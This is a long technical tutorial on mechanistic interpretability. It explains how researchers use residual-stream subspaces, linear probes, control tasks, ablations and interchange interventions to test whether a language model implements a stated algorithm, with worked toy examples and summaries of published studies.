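# Using residual-stream subspaces to test whether a model implements an explicit algorithm

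## Residual streams, subspaces and explicit algorithms

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and predicts the next piece of text. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computation between the input and the prediction. In one of its methods, a researcher guesses an algorithm the model might use to solve a task, then looks inside the model for the quantities that algorithm would have to compute. The researcher searches the vector that carries information from layer to layer, usually only a small part of it. A successful search is easy to overinterpret, so the terms need careful definition before any experiment is discussed.

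### What the layers read and write

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector of d numbers. That vector is the residual stream at that position. The layers do not replace it. They add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer ℓ as two additions:

h′_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

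h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h stands for the residual stream at all positions. Attn is the attention module, which moves information between positions. Each of its "heads" reads from the stream at some positions and writes to the stream at another. MLP is the multi-layer perceptron, which works on every position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the "neurons"), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to d numbers. By recursion, the residual stream at layer ℓ is the original encoding of the tokens plus everything the attention and MLP modules have written so far. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

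This view of transformers owes much to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and the layers communicate only through it. What one layer writes stays in the stream until another layer removes it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this erasure, including neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights.

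The additive picture leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each read. Barez and colleagues note that, for a fixed input, this step is close to a linear map with a single scale factor. Most of it folds into the neighbouring matrices, but the factor differs from input to input, which matters when someone puts activations from one input into another.

### Why a quantity need not have its own coordinate

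Nothing in the architecture encourages a single coordinate of the residual stream to represent a particular feature, such as the grammatical subject. Every layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by some matrix W. Suppose we rotate the stream with a rotation matrix R, so that h becomes Rh, and replace W with WRᵀ. The layer still receives WRᵀRh = Wh. If we also rotate every layer's output to match, the model behaves identically even though the coordinates hold different numbers. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the residual stream has no privileged basis. This argument doesn't apply to the neurons inside an MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately and a rotation would change the result.

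Suppose a toy residual stream has three dimensions. One layer writes a quantity q by adding q times the direction (0, 1/√2, 1/√2), and another writes r by adding r times (0, 1/√2, −1/√2). The second coordinate then holds (q + r)/√2 and the third holds (q − r)/√2. Adding these two coordinates and dividing by √2 gives q, which neither coordinate gives alone.

A *subspace* is the set of all linear combinations of a few chosen directions. Researchers represent it with a matrix P whose columns span the subspace and are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to the others. The *projection* of a vector h onto the subspace is then PPᵀh. The product Pᵀh gives the component of h along each column, and multiplying by P combines these components into a vector in the full space.

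Take h = (3, 1, 2) and the subspace spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1/√2, 1/√2). The amount along the first direction is 3. Along the other it is (1 + 2)/√2, about 2.12. Multiplying back gives

PPᵀh = 3·(1, 0, 0) + (3/√2)·(0, 1/√2, 1/√2) = (3, 1.5, 1.5).

The remainder, h − PPᵀh = (0, −0.5, 0.5), is orthogonal to the subspace. In the toy stream, the projection keeps q, and the remainder is exactly the contribution of r. The two parts add up to h, so an experimenter can change one without changing the other.

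A projection can be computed for any P, even a random one, so it is not evidence by itself, and the choice of directions needs a justification. Interpreting the projection also requires assuming that the model stores the quantity along linear directions. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples in which the encoding is nonlinear or spread over several interacting subspaces.

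Another difficulty is that many neurons share the stream's limited dimensions. An MLP module typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues count a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions writing to the stream by halfway through a 50-layer model. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. A subspace chosen for one variable would then also contain small amounts of information about many others. This too remains a hypothesis for large language models.

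### What counts as an explicit algorithm

From here on, an "explicit algorithm" means a procedure that a researcher states in advance, with named variables, an operation that computes each variable from earlier ones, and an order of steps. The algorithm is explicit because the researcher has stated it, and the model does not have to store it as a list of instructions.

Here is a small one. The input is three digits x, y and z, and the output is the last digit of their sum.

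1. Compute s = x + y.
2. Compute t = s + z.
3. Output the last digit of t.

For the digits 7, 5 and 6, the algorithm gives s = 12, t = 18 and the answer 8. A model that answers correctly on all 1,000 possible inputs may follow these steps, or it may contain a table with 1,000 rows, one of which links 7, 5, 6 to 8. It may also combine two partial rules. The first rule counts the odd digits; there are two, so the answer is even. The second uses only the digits' remainders after division by 5. These are 2, 0 and 1, which add to 3, so the answer must be 3 or 8. Only 8 satisfies both rules, and the model can find it this way without computing s = 12.

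More testing cannot separate these candidates, because they give the same output for every input. On larger tasks, tests cover only a fraction of the inputs, so even more candidates fit the results, although new inputs can rule out a table of memorised cases. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports a case in which varying the inputs was informative. GPT-3, an early large language model, had matched nine-year-old children on standard stories that test whether the reader can track another person's false belief. Its performance dropped sharply when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to the stories that left the required inference intact. This counts against the explanation that GPT-3 had scored well by making that inference. If the model had passed, it would still have been unclear what computation produced its answers.

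The candidates differ in what they predict about the model's internals. If the model follows the three steps, some internal state should be the same for 7 + 5, 8 + 4 and 6 + 6, and changing that state should change the answer in a predictable way. A model that uses the table need not have such a state.

### Represented, used, implemented

Three claims about s are easy to run together, and experiments of quite different kinds support them.

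The weakest claim is that the model *represents* s, meaning that someone can read its value from the activations. The usual tool is a linear probe, a linear readout trained to predict s while the model stays fixed. The example shows how little a probe's success may mean. Any model that solves the task has to keep information about x and y for a while. If it keeps x along one direction and y along another, x + y is a weighted sum of coordinates, and a linear probe will recover s perfectly, even from a model that works entirely by odd-and-even counts and remainders. In that case the probe adds x to y, though the model never does. Millière and Buckner compare this to block letters thrown into a pond. A sensitive enough apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but this would be no reason to think that the pond represents the word in any richer sense.

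To show that the model *uses* s, an experimenter has to change s. Millière and Buckner take their criterion from the interventionist account of causation, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Suppose the experimenter replaces the code for s = 12 with the code for s = 9 and leaves z = 6 alone. The algorithm would now give the answer 5. If the model still answers 8, its output did not depend on the code at that layer and position. If it answers 2, the activations affect the output, but there is little reason to think they carry s. The experiment supports the claim that the model uses s only if the model gives the answers the algorithm would give over many such replacements.

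The strongest claim is that the model *implements* the algorithm, meaning that it computes every variable from the right earlier ones, in the stated order. Showing that the model uses s does not establish this. The model might compute s and then use a lookup table with 190 rows, one for each pair of a sum from 0 to 18 and a digit z, without computing t. It might also run two procedures in parallel. An analysis can identify a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, which Barez and colleagues count among the standing limitations of mechanistic work. Philosophers also disagree about what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation.

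Each of these claims includes the weaker ones, and the inference does not run the other way.

### Symbols, and an old quarrel about networks

An explicit algorithm doesn't have to be symbolic. The digit example works only on numbers, whereas symbolic processing requires variables that can be bound to any value and operations that work the same way whatever the value is. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple test. The prompt shows that "twice x" becomes "x x", and the model has to complete "twice a" with "a a". A model might succeed because it knows the English word "twice", so the test should also work when "twice" is replaced with "thrice", which contradicts the word's meaning, or with a made-up string such as "GBq3". A system that binds x to whatever follows the first word and copies it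 passes all three versions, but there is no reason to expect this of a system that relies on associations with familiar words.

Cognitive scientists argued about whether neural networks can do this at all long before transformers existed. The classicists held that thinking is the manipulation of structured symbols. The connectionists modelled it with networks of simple units that pass activation along weighted connections. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) set out the classicist case in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. In their view, both camps accept internal representations but disagree about structure. In a classical system, complex representations have parts that are themselves representations, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. The system's processes also respond to that structure, so a single operation can turn any expression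 of the form P&Q into P, however complicated P is.

They illustrate this with two machines that both infer A from A&B. The classical machine has a tape, and when an expression of the form P&Q appears there, the machine writes P. The mark for A is literally part of the mark for A&B. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" with a connection that excites another node labelled "A". The first node has no parts, although its label does, and swapping the labels doesn't change how the machine runs. The two machines behave alike on the input A&B, so the argument is about mechanism, as with the digits above.

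Fodor and Pylyshyn's main positive argument was systematicity: the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones, as one would expect if both are built from the same parts. They allowed that a network could implement a classical system, in which case connectionism would be a theory of the underlying machinery and not a rival account of thought. They also denied that the dispute was about explicit rules, since a classical system can work without consulting any. They added that a system containing symbolic expressions is not classical unless its operation depends on their structure. This bears directly on later experiments, because a model must use the structure as well as represent it to qualify as classical.

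Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that the premise was false, because connectionists had made many attempts to build structured representations. The most detailed proposal of this kind was Smolensky's (1990) *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, which began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

Adding the vectors for two names records who is involved but not who did what. If Ann is the vector (1, 0) and Bob is (0, 1), "Ann thanks Bob" and "Bob thanks Ann" both add up to (1, 1). One remedy is to reserve a separate block of units, or register, for each role. Smolensky thought registers were unnatural in a network because the variables themselves would not be distributed. He gave each role a vector too, and bound a filler (such as Ann) to its role (such as the person thanking) by multiplying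 every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector.

Take (0.6, 0.8) for the agent and (0.8, −0.6) for the patient. Then "Ann thanks Bob" is the sum of two products, written here with one row for each number in the role vector:

| | Agent × Ann | Patient × Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Row 2 | (0.8, 0) | (0, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |

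With the names exchanged, the rows become (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), so the two sentences now differ. Weighting the original sentence's rows by the agent's role vector and adding them gives the agent, Ann: 0.6·(0.6, 0.8) + 0.8·(0.8, −0.6) = (1, 0). The patient's contribution cancels because the role vectors are at right angles. More generally, Smolensky and colleagues prove that exact recovery only requires the role vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others.

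Laid end to end, the rows make the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0.8, −0.6). No single number in it represents the agent, but the agent's filler has its own subspace, spanned by (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8). The amounts along these two directions are again 1 and 0. Overwriting also works here, since subtracting agent × Ann and adding agent × Bob makes the vector encode "Bob thanks Bob" without changing the patient. A classicist may still object that Ann is not part of this vector in the way that a mark is part of a longer mark on a tape. Whether that matters depends on whether anything downstream extracts the filler and acts on it, which researchers can investigate.

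Smolensky expected a network that merely implemented a symbolic program to inherit the brittleness of symbolic AI. He thought instead that the information in a network often has a useful symbolic description, while the processing consists mostly of satisfying many soft constraints in parallel. The same may be true of language models, in which case a researcher could find roles and fillers in clean subspaces even though the model runs no step-by-step symbolic algorithm.

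Gary Marcus's *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) belongs to the same debate, which Smolensky and colleagues describe as being about the kinds of generalisation that symbolic models are built to support. They wrote a symbolic program for filling in templates and compiled it into the weights of a modified transformer, with tensor products as the format of its residual stream. This shows that a network of this type can process symbols. But they designed the weights by hand, and they offer the mechanism as a hypothesis to test in transformers that learn from data.

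## Finding a subspace that carries a variable

Smolensky and colleagues chose where their compiled transformer would store roles and fillers. In a transformer trained on data, nobody knows in advance which directions hold a variable, or whether any do. Researchers have to estimate the directions from recorded activations, and several choices they make beforehand can spoil the estimate.

### From a candidate variable to a held-out test

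In the earlier example of the three-digit algorithm, the variable is s = x + y and the prompt is "7 + 5 + 6 =". Each position in a typical language model receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the token for y is the first position where the model can compute s. The model might compute s there or at a later position, such as the equals sign, and at any layer. Researchers therefore usually choose one or a few positions and fit a separate estimate of the subspace at every layer.

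In a typical case, *Inside the Loop* (2026) gives a model a permutation, a table sending each item to another, and asks where a walk through the table ends after a number of hops. The variables of the obvious algorithm are the intermediate stops. The researchers trained one linear classifier for every combination of layer and hop, always at the token just before the answer. Some studies, such as *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), instead average the activations over all positions. This avoids having to choose a position, but it can dilute a variable that the model stores at a single token.

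The researcher then runs the model on many inputs, saves the activations, labels each with the value the algorithm assigns, and sets some aside for testing. In the digit example, the activation at y depends only on x and y, so there are just 100 distinct vectors, however many values of z the researcher adds. A random split would put copies of the same vector in both sets, and a probe could score perfectly by memorising pairs. If the researcher holds out whole pairs instead, a probe that has seen 7 + 5 must give 12 for 8 + 4, a pair it has not seen. *Inside the Loop* does the same with permutations, using 4,000 prompts for fitting and 1,000 for testing, with no permutation in both sets.

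*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter split, training each probe on one vocabulary and testing it on another. It also probes only what a layer adds to the residual stream, h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ. The stream carries forward what earlier layers added, so a successful probe on the whole state doesn't show which layer computed the variable.

High accuracy on the training data is almost no evidence that a subspace carries the variable. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and a linear boundary can perfectly separate 1,000 points in general position in that space, even if they are labeled at random.

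### What each estimator optimises

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) uses no labels. It chooses the k orthonormal columns of P that maximise the variance of the projected activations, trace(PᵀΣP), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the original activations. These columns are the k eigenvectors of Σ with the largest eigenvalues.

The *difference of class means* is the average activation for one value of the variable minus the average for another. The two averages are furthest apart along this direction, which doesn't depend on how widely the activations vary around them. For a variable with m values, the class means span at most m − 1 dimensions around the overall mean, so the means for the 19 possible values of s would span at most 18.

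A *linear probe* is trained to minimise prediction error. For a numerical variable v, this typically means finding the weights w and constant b that minimise the sum of (wᵀh + b − v)² over the training examples. For classes, the probe is usually a logistic regression.

The difference of class means, a linear probe and the first principal component can all give different directions. Suppose a two-dimensional residual stream holds h = (v + n, n), where v is 1 or −1 with equal probability and n is unrelated information with mean 0 and variance 9. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference is along (1, 0). The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels n and recovers v exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). The first principal component is about (0.73, 0.69). It accounts for 97% of the total variance, but only about 3% of the variance along it comes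 from v.

Neither labelled estimate is wrong, because the first recovers how v enters the stream and the second recovers how to read v despite n. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of language models' medical errors, found the same kind of difference between probe weights and vectors built from contrasts between classes. They pointed in different directions but sorted errors into three types about equally well, with accuracies of 51.2% and 51.5%, against 34.6% for a random control. Good accuracy therefore doesn't identify a unique direction, which matters when someone wants to change the variable.

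All these methods except PCA require the researcher to name the variable first. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, try to find the variables' subspaces without names or labels. They reason that a variable has only one value at a time. If the subject of a sentence is Alice, it isn't Bob. Because these values never occur together, a model can fit their codes into few dimensions with little interference. Values of different variables do occur together, and their codes would interfere unless they were nearly at right angles, so each variable should tend to have its own subspace.

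Their method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), multiplies every activation by an orthogonal matrix R and cuts the resulting coordinates into blocks. Within each block s it finds the nearest neighbour n* of each activation n, and it trains R to make these distances small:

minimise over R: (1/N) Σ_s Σ_n dist(ĥ_n^(s), ĥ_(n*)^(s)), subject to RᵀR = I

Here ĥ_n^(s) is block s of Rh_n. Short distances indicate a good split. For example, one subspace might hold one of ten names and another might hold one of ten positions. If the blocks match the subspaces, each block contains only ten patterns, so almost every activation has a close neighbour. A block that mixes the two may contain up to a hundred patterns, so the neighbours are further away. The block sizes are set separately. Training starts with small, equal blocks and merges any two whose mutual information, a measure of how much knowing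 one reduces uncertainty about the other, stays above a threshold.

In a toy model with 40 features in two exclusive groups, packed into 12 dimensions, NDM recovered the two groups almost perfectly. Huang and Hahn then tried GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had located several variables, such as the previous token and the subject's name. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with its contents on another input, and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect on the output was in a few subspaces. The coefficient is 0 for an even spread and approaches 1 when a single subspace has all the effect. NDM averaged 0.71, compared with 0.38 and 0.32 for the two PCA splits. Clustered features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activations from a few active features out of many, reached 0.56.

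The 0.71 is somewhat inflated, because Huang and Hahn report the settings that scored best on these same tests. On two of the five tests, the clustered features also gave the more concentrated effect, before any adjustment for the subspaces' size or variance. The smallest starting blocks in the language-model experiments have 32 dimensions, so a variable with few values, such as a carry in addition, would probably share its block with other information. Still, the blocks were often interpretable. At one layer, four subspaces for the token "a" separately encoded the current token, the preceding token, the position in the text and the general topic. A researcher testing for a particular algorithm would still have to check whether any block matches one of its variables.

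### Controls and the errors they catch

Any large enough subspace contains some information about most variables. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional stream captures, on average, k/d of a vector's squared length, and with k in the hundreds a probe may recover a good deal from it. Comparing a candidate subspace with random subspaces of equal rank shows whether its directions carry more information about the variable than any projection of that size would. In Huang and Hahn's tests, a random rotation cut into blocks of the same sizes as NDM's scored 0.21.

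Running the same analysis on an untrained network helps catch a different mistake, which is attributing to learning what the input and the architecture already provide. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and a standard analysis found responsive regions. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an early language model, after replacing its weights with random ones. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the network's principal components correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe also predicted this to some extent.

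The correlations, like the salmon's responses, come from running too many tests. Someone who checks 500 combinations of layer and component at the 5% level should expect 25 to pass by chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons deals with this, and so does settling the analysis beforehand. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) trained 7,744 classifiers, but it fixed the settings first and reported every layer instead of picking the best one on the test data. A probe's success on a random network is harder to remove, because information about the words can survive random layers. In that case, the probe has to do clearly better on the trained network than on the untrained one.

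Regression on the raw inputs shows whether a linear readout needs the network at all. For s = x + y it does not, so a researcher would do better to look for the carry or the last digit of x + y. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used this control and the untrained network together, on a model that extracts the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. Their score was R², the share of a variable's variance that the readout predicts:

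| Variable | Raw N, B and D | Residual stream, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| N/Bᴰ | 0.50 | 0.96 |

The probes did much better on the network's activations than on the raw inputs, but they also worked on networks with their initial random weights, in some cases nearly as well. Using only the raw-input control would therefore have overestimated what the model learned. Training closed 98% of the gap between the initial score and a perfect one for Bᴰ, but never more than about a third of it for the quotient. The probes probably worked on random networks because even these mix their inputs nonlinearly in many ways, and a linear readout can combine the mixtures to compute what it could not from three raw numbers.

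For text, a natural raw-input control is a classifier that sees only which words occur. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* requires its probes for moral content to beat such a baseline by ten percentage points on sentences where the combination of words matters.

The probe itself may also do the work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appears, and trained the probe to predict these arbitrary labels. Success on this task can only come from memorising which word has which label. They called the gap between real and control accuracy *selectivity*. On ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, the results were:

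| Probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the arbitrary one. Accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier for a probe to identify the word and look up its label.

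Later work questioned how to interpret the control score. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that control accuracy may not come entirely from the probe, because random labels might be recoverable from the representation. Its own method scored 74.48% on a control task, although other tests suggested that the probe was learning little by itself. Hewitt and Liang's score also depends on the probe's settings, such as hidden layer size. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which needs less tuning.

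Researchers still use control tasks, and they now design the arbitrary labels to test for the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by using only the position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs. When the variable was the current arrangement of three objects, which has six possible values, the control probes scored about 17.7%, as much as position alone allows, and the real probe on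 a transformer reached 93.8%.

### What a two-dimensional plot leaves out

Many papers present a subspace as a scatter plot of the first two principal components. Clean clusters in such a plot do not establish that the model organises the task around whatever separates them. Points that coincide in the plot may be far apart in the other dimensions, and a variable may be missing from the plot only because it accounts for little of the variance.

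In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on 32 binary inputs to report two unrelated features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each feature determined one output, and the network learned both perfectly. But in the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over half the variance and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no visible trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly. Its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

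Variance is a poor measure of importance. If a balanced binary feature moves the activations by a distance g along some direction, it contributes g²/4 to the variance. A tenfold difference in variance therefore corresponds to only about a threefold difference in distance, which a later layer can offset with weights about three times as large. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along each feature's direction and confirmed that the network used both features. Each shift flipped the matching output without changing the other, and the hard feature needed the smaller shift.

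Part of the bias comes from learning order, as easy features are usually learned first. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it. The rest seems to arise because a nonlinear feature can be computed in many ways, each with its own intermediate quantities, which spread the representation over more dimensions. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. Transformers also had biases, for example towards features that came earlier in their output. One type of image network had the opposite bias, representing shape more strongly than colour although colour was easier to learn.

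The hard feature also became difficult to see in t-SNE plots, which use a nonlinear method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, once the network had enough easy features to learn. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, warn that intervention experiments inherit this bias, because researchers usually intervene on directions that PCA, regression or clustering has already found. Such an experiment can confirm that the model uses those directions, but researchers may never test an equally important variable that the model encodes more weakly.

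### A projection that works only on familiar inputs

Running the model on the projection alone is a stronger test than plotting it. If the model behaves as before, the subspace seems to hold everything that matters to its behavior. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed that a model simplified this way can match the original on one set of inputs but not on another.

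Researchers trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. To close the right bracket, a model has to find the most recent one still open. It does this by comparing *queries* and *keys*, vectors that an attention head computes from the residual stream and that determine how much it reads from each position. The researchers projected the second layer's queries and keys onto the few directions in which they varied most on the training data. With only four dimensions, the simplified model's predictions nearly matched the original's on familiar bracket patterns, but they differed considerably on unfamiliar ones, where the original was still almost perfect. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model failed in some cases at nesting depths of 11 and 12 that the original handled.

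The few strongest directions seem to have captured coarse facts, such as whether the depth was odd or even, which are often enough for familiar strings. The finer distinctions needed for new strings were encoded more weakly, or hardly varied in the data used to compute the projection. The experiment examined small models, one component at a time, but Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps were widest where a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code, and they did not appear on Java code with deeper nesting than in training.

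Probes can fail in the same way. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a probe for nesting depth restricted to the first ten principal components had an R² of 0.08 on familiar strings and −3.25 on longer ones. A negative R² means the probe did worse than guessing the average. Using every dimension helped on familiar strings, but no version of the probe had a positive R² on longer or deeper strings. A held-out set from the training distribution would not have revealed this failure.

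### When the search finds nothing

Suppose a model stores two binary variables a and b along separate axes, and the researcher is looking for c, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The points with c = 1 are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and those with c = 0 are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both groups have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line separates the groups. A linear probe therefore misses c. A probe with a hidden layer would recover c, but it might compute c from a and b itself, just as a linear probe can add x to y.

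A search can fail because the model doesn't compute the variable, because it does so at a different layer or position, or because it encodes the variable in a form other than the one the estimator assumes. The failure alone doesn't show which of these reasons apply. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) gives an example from models trained on arithmetic. Its probes included circular ones, which map the residual stream to a point in the plane and read a digit from the angle. These predicted the answer's digits much less accurately than the models produced them. The paper concludes that the digits were present in some other format, which is more plausible than their being absent, since the models went on to write them correctly.

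In principle, a system can carry out an algorithm exactly while encoding its variables in a way that no simple readout can recover. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to carry out any algebraic computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every variable of the algorithm is present at every step, but only in encrypted form. Such schemes are very slow, so a trained network is unlikely to use anything like them.

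A negative result is more informative when the same procedure succeeds on another variable in the same activations. In the bracket study, a linear probe for the type of the most recent open bracket was perfect on familiar, longer and deeper strings. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, probes decoded carries well, but those for the result digit averaged between 19.4% and 22.8%, below the 25.2% expected from always guessing the most common digit. The digit probes could have picked up some information and still scored below this baseline, because their training gave rare digits extra weight and so discouraged guessing the most common one. The paper claims only that it found no evidence that a single linear probe reliably recovers the digit at the two positions it tested.

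## Testing whether the model uses what the subspace carries

A probe may be able to read a variable that the model doesn't use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) gives an example of a small network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the answer. To test whether the model uses a variable, a researcher has to change the projection onto the subspace partway through a run, let the remaining layers continue as usual, and look at the output.

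### Removing, keeping and exchanging a projection

Take the toy state h = (3, 1, 2) again, and let P contain only the direction (0, 1/√2, 1/√2), which carries q. Let μ = (1, 1, 1) be the average state over some collection of inputs, and let h_source = (0, 4, 2) be the state on another input. The usual operations then give:

| Operation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation to zero | h − PPᵀh | (3, −0.5, 0.5) |
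| Ablation to the mean | h − PPᵀ(h − μ) | (3, 0.5, 1.5) |
| Retention around the mean | μ + PPᵀ(h − μ) | (1, 1.5, 1.5) |
| Interchange | h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base), with h_base = h | (3, 2.5, 3.5) |

After the interchange, the state has the source's q and the base's r.

Ablation tests whether the model needs the subspace. If accuracy falls, the later layers depended on something in it, though perhaps not on the variable the researcher had in mind. It is also slightly misleading to say that ablation "removes" the variable, because it can leave a valid value in its place. If a model represents the sum s of two digits as s times some direction, ablation to zero sets s to 0, which is a valid sum. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider ablation to the mean slightly more principled, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. But the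 mean can also be a valid value. For evenly distributed digits, it sets s to 9, so the one input in ten whose digits add up to 9 is unaffected.

An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with an analogy to logic gates. If component C responds when either A or B is active, disabling A changes nothing while B is active, even though A normally contributes. Similarly, when researchers disable certain attention heads in a language model, backup heads compensate for part of the lost effect, about 70% in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

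In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, probes could read the nesting depth and the distance between brackets, but ablating the directions they found barely changed how well the models matched distant brackets. For distance, ablating a random subspace of the same rank did more damage. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for a random connection. Further interventions, on the queries and keys, indicated that the same directions help determine where attention goes, so the ablations are better evidence that the directions are unnecessary than that the models don't use them.

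Retention tests whether the subspace is enough. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, take μ from neutral text and apply the formula at every token position, so later layers receive information about the particular input only through a few directions. This test has the opposite weakness. If C needs both A and B, keeping only one of them fails the test, even though each is essential. Retention also does not identify what the subspace carries. Near the end of the network, a subspace containing only the final answer would pass, regardless of the algorithm that produced it.

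An interchange intervention is more specific because it replaces one real value with another, and the candidate algorithm predicts the resulting output. It can only reveal things that differ between the two inputs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate whatever tracks the person, but not whatever encodes that the answer is a country. A successful swap also doesn't rule out that the same information travels by other routes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that patching identifies a sufficient way to control the behaviour, which may be neither necessary nor unique.

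### States that no input produces

All of these operations can create a state that the model never reaches on its own. Ablation and retention can discard most of a vector, and the next layer normalisation then enlarges what is left. Centring the operations on a mean reduces this problem, but the mean may also be unnatural. For example, if the states form two clusters, their mean lies in the gap between them.

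Interchange interventions combine parts of two natural states, but the combined state can be inconsistent. Suppose the digits are 7 and 5 and the experimenter changes the code for s from 12 to 9. The rest of the stream may still encode the 7 and the 5. No ordinary input produces that combination, and a later layer might add the digits again and undo the change.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that it is hard to avoid unnatural states when mixing parts of natural ones. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside. They prove that swapping coordinates eventually produces a point outside the natural region unless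 that region is a box aligned with the axes. A subspace swap is a coordinate swap after a rotation, so the same argument applies. They also found a measurable gap between natural and altered states for three commonly used methods.

An unnatural state is often harmless. If the next matrix maps the unnatural part of the state to zero, the computation continues as if that part were absent. The state becomes a problem when it activates a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a unit in a toy network computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero on every natural state. They take the state (0, 0, 1, 0), which belongs to one class, and add the difference between the two classes' mean states, a common variant of patching. This gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5 and is the only active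 unit, and the network's decision flips to the other class. The experimenter expected this answer, but the network reached it through a unit that no natural state activates.

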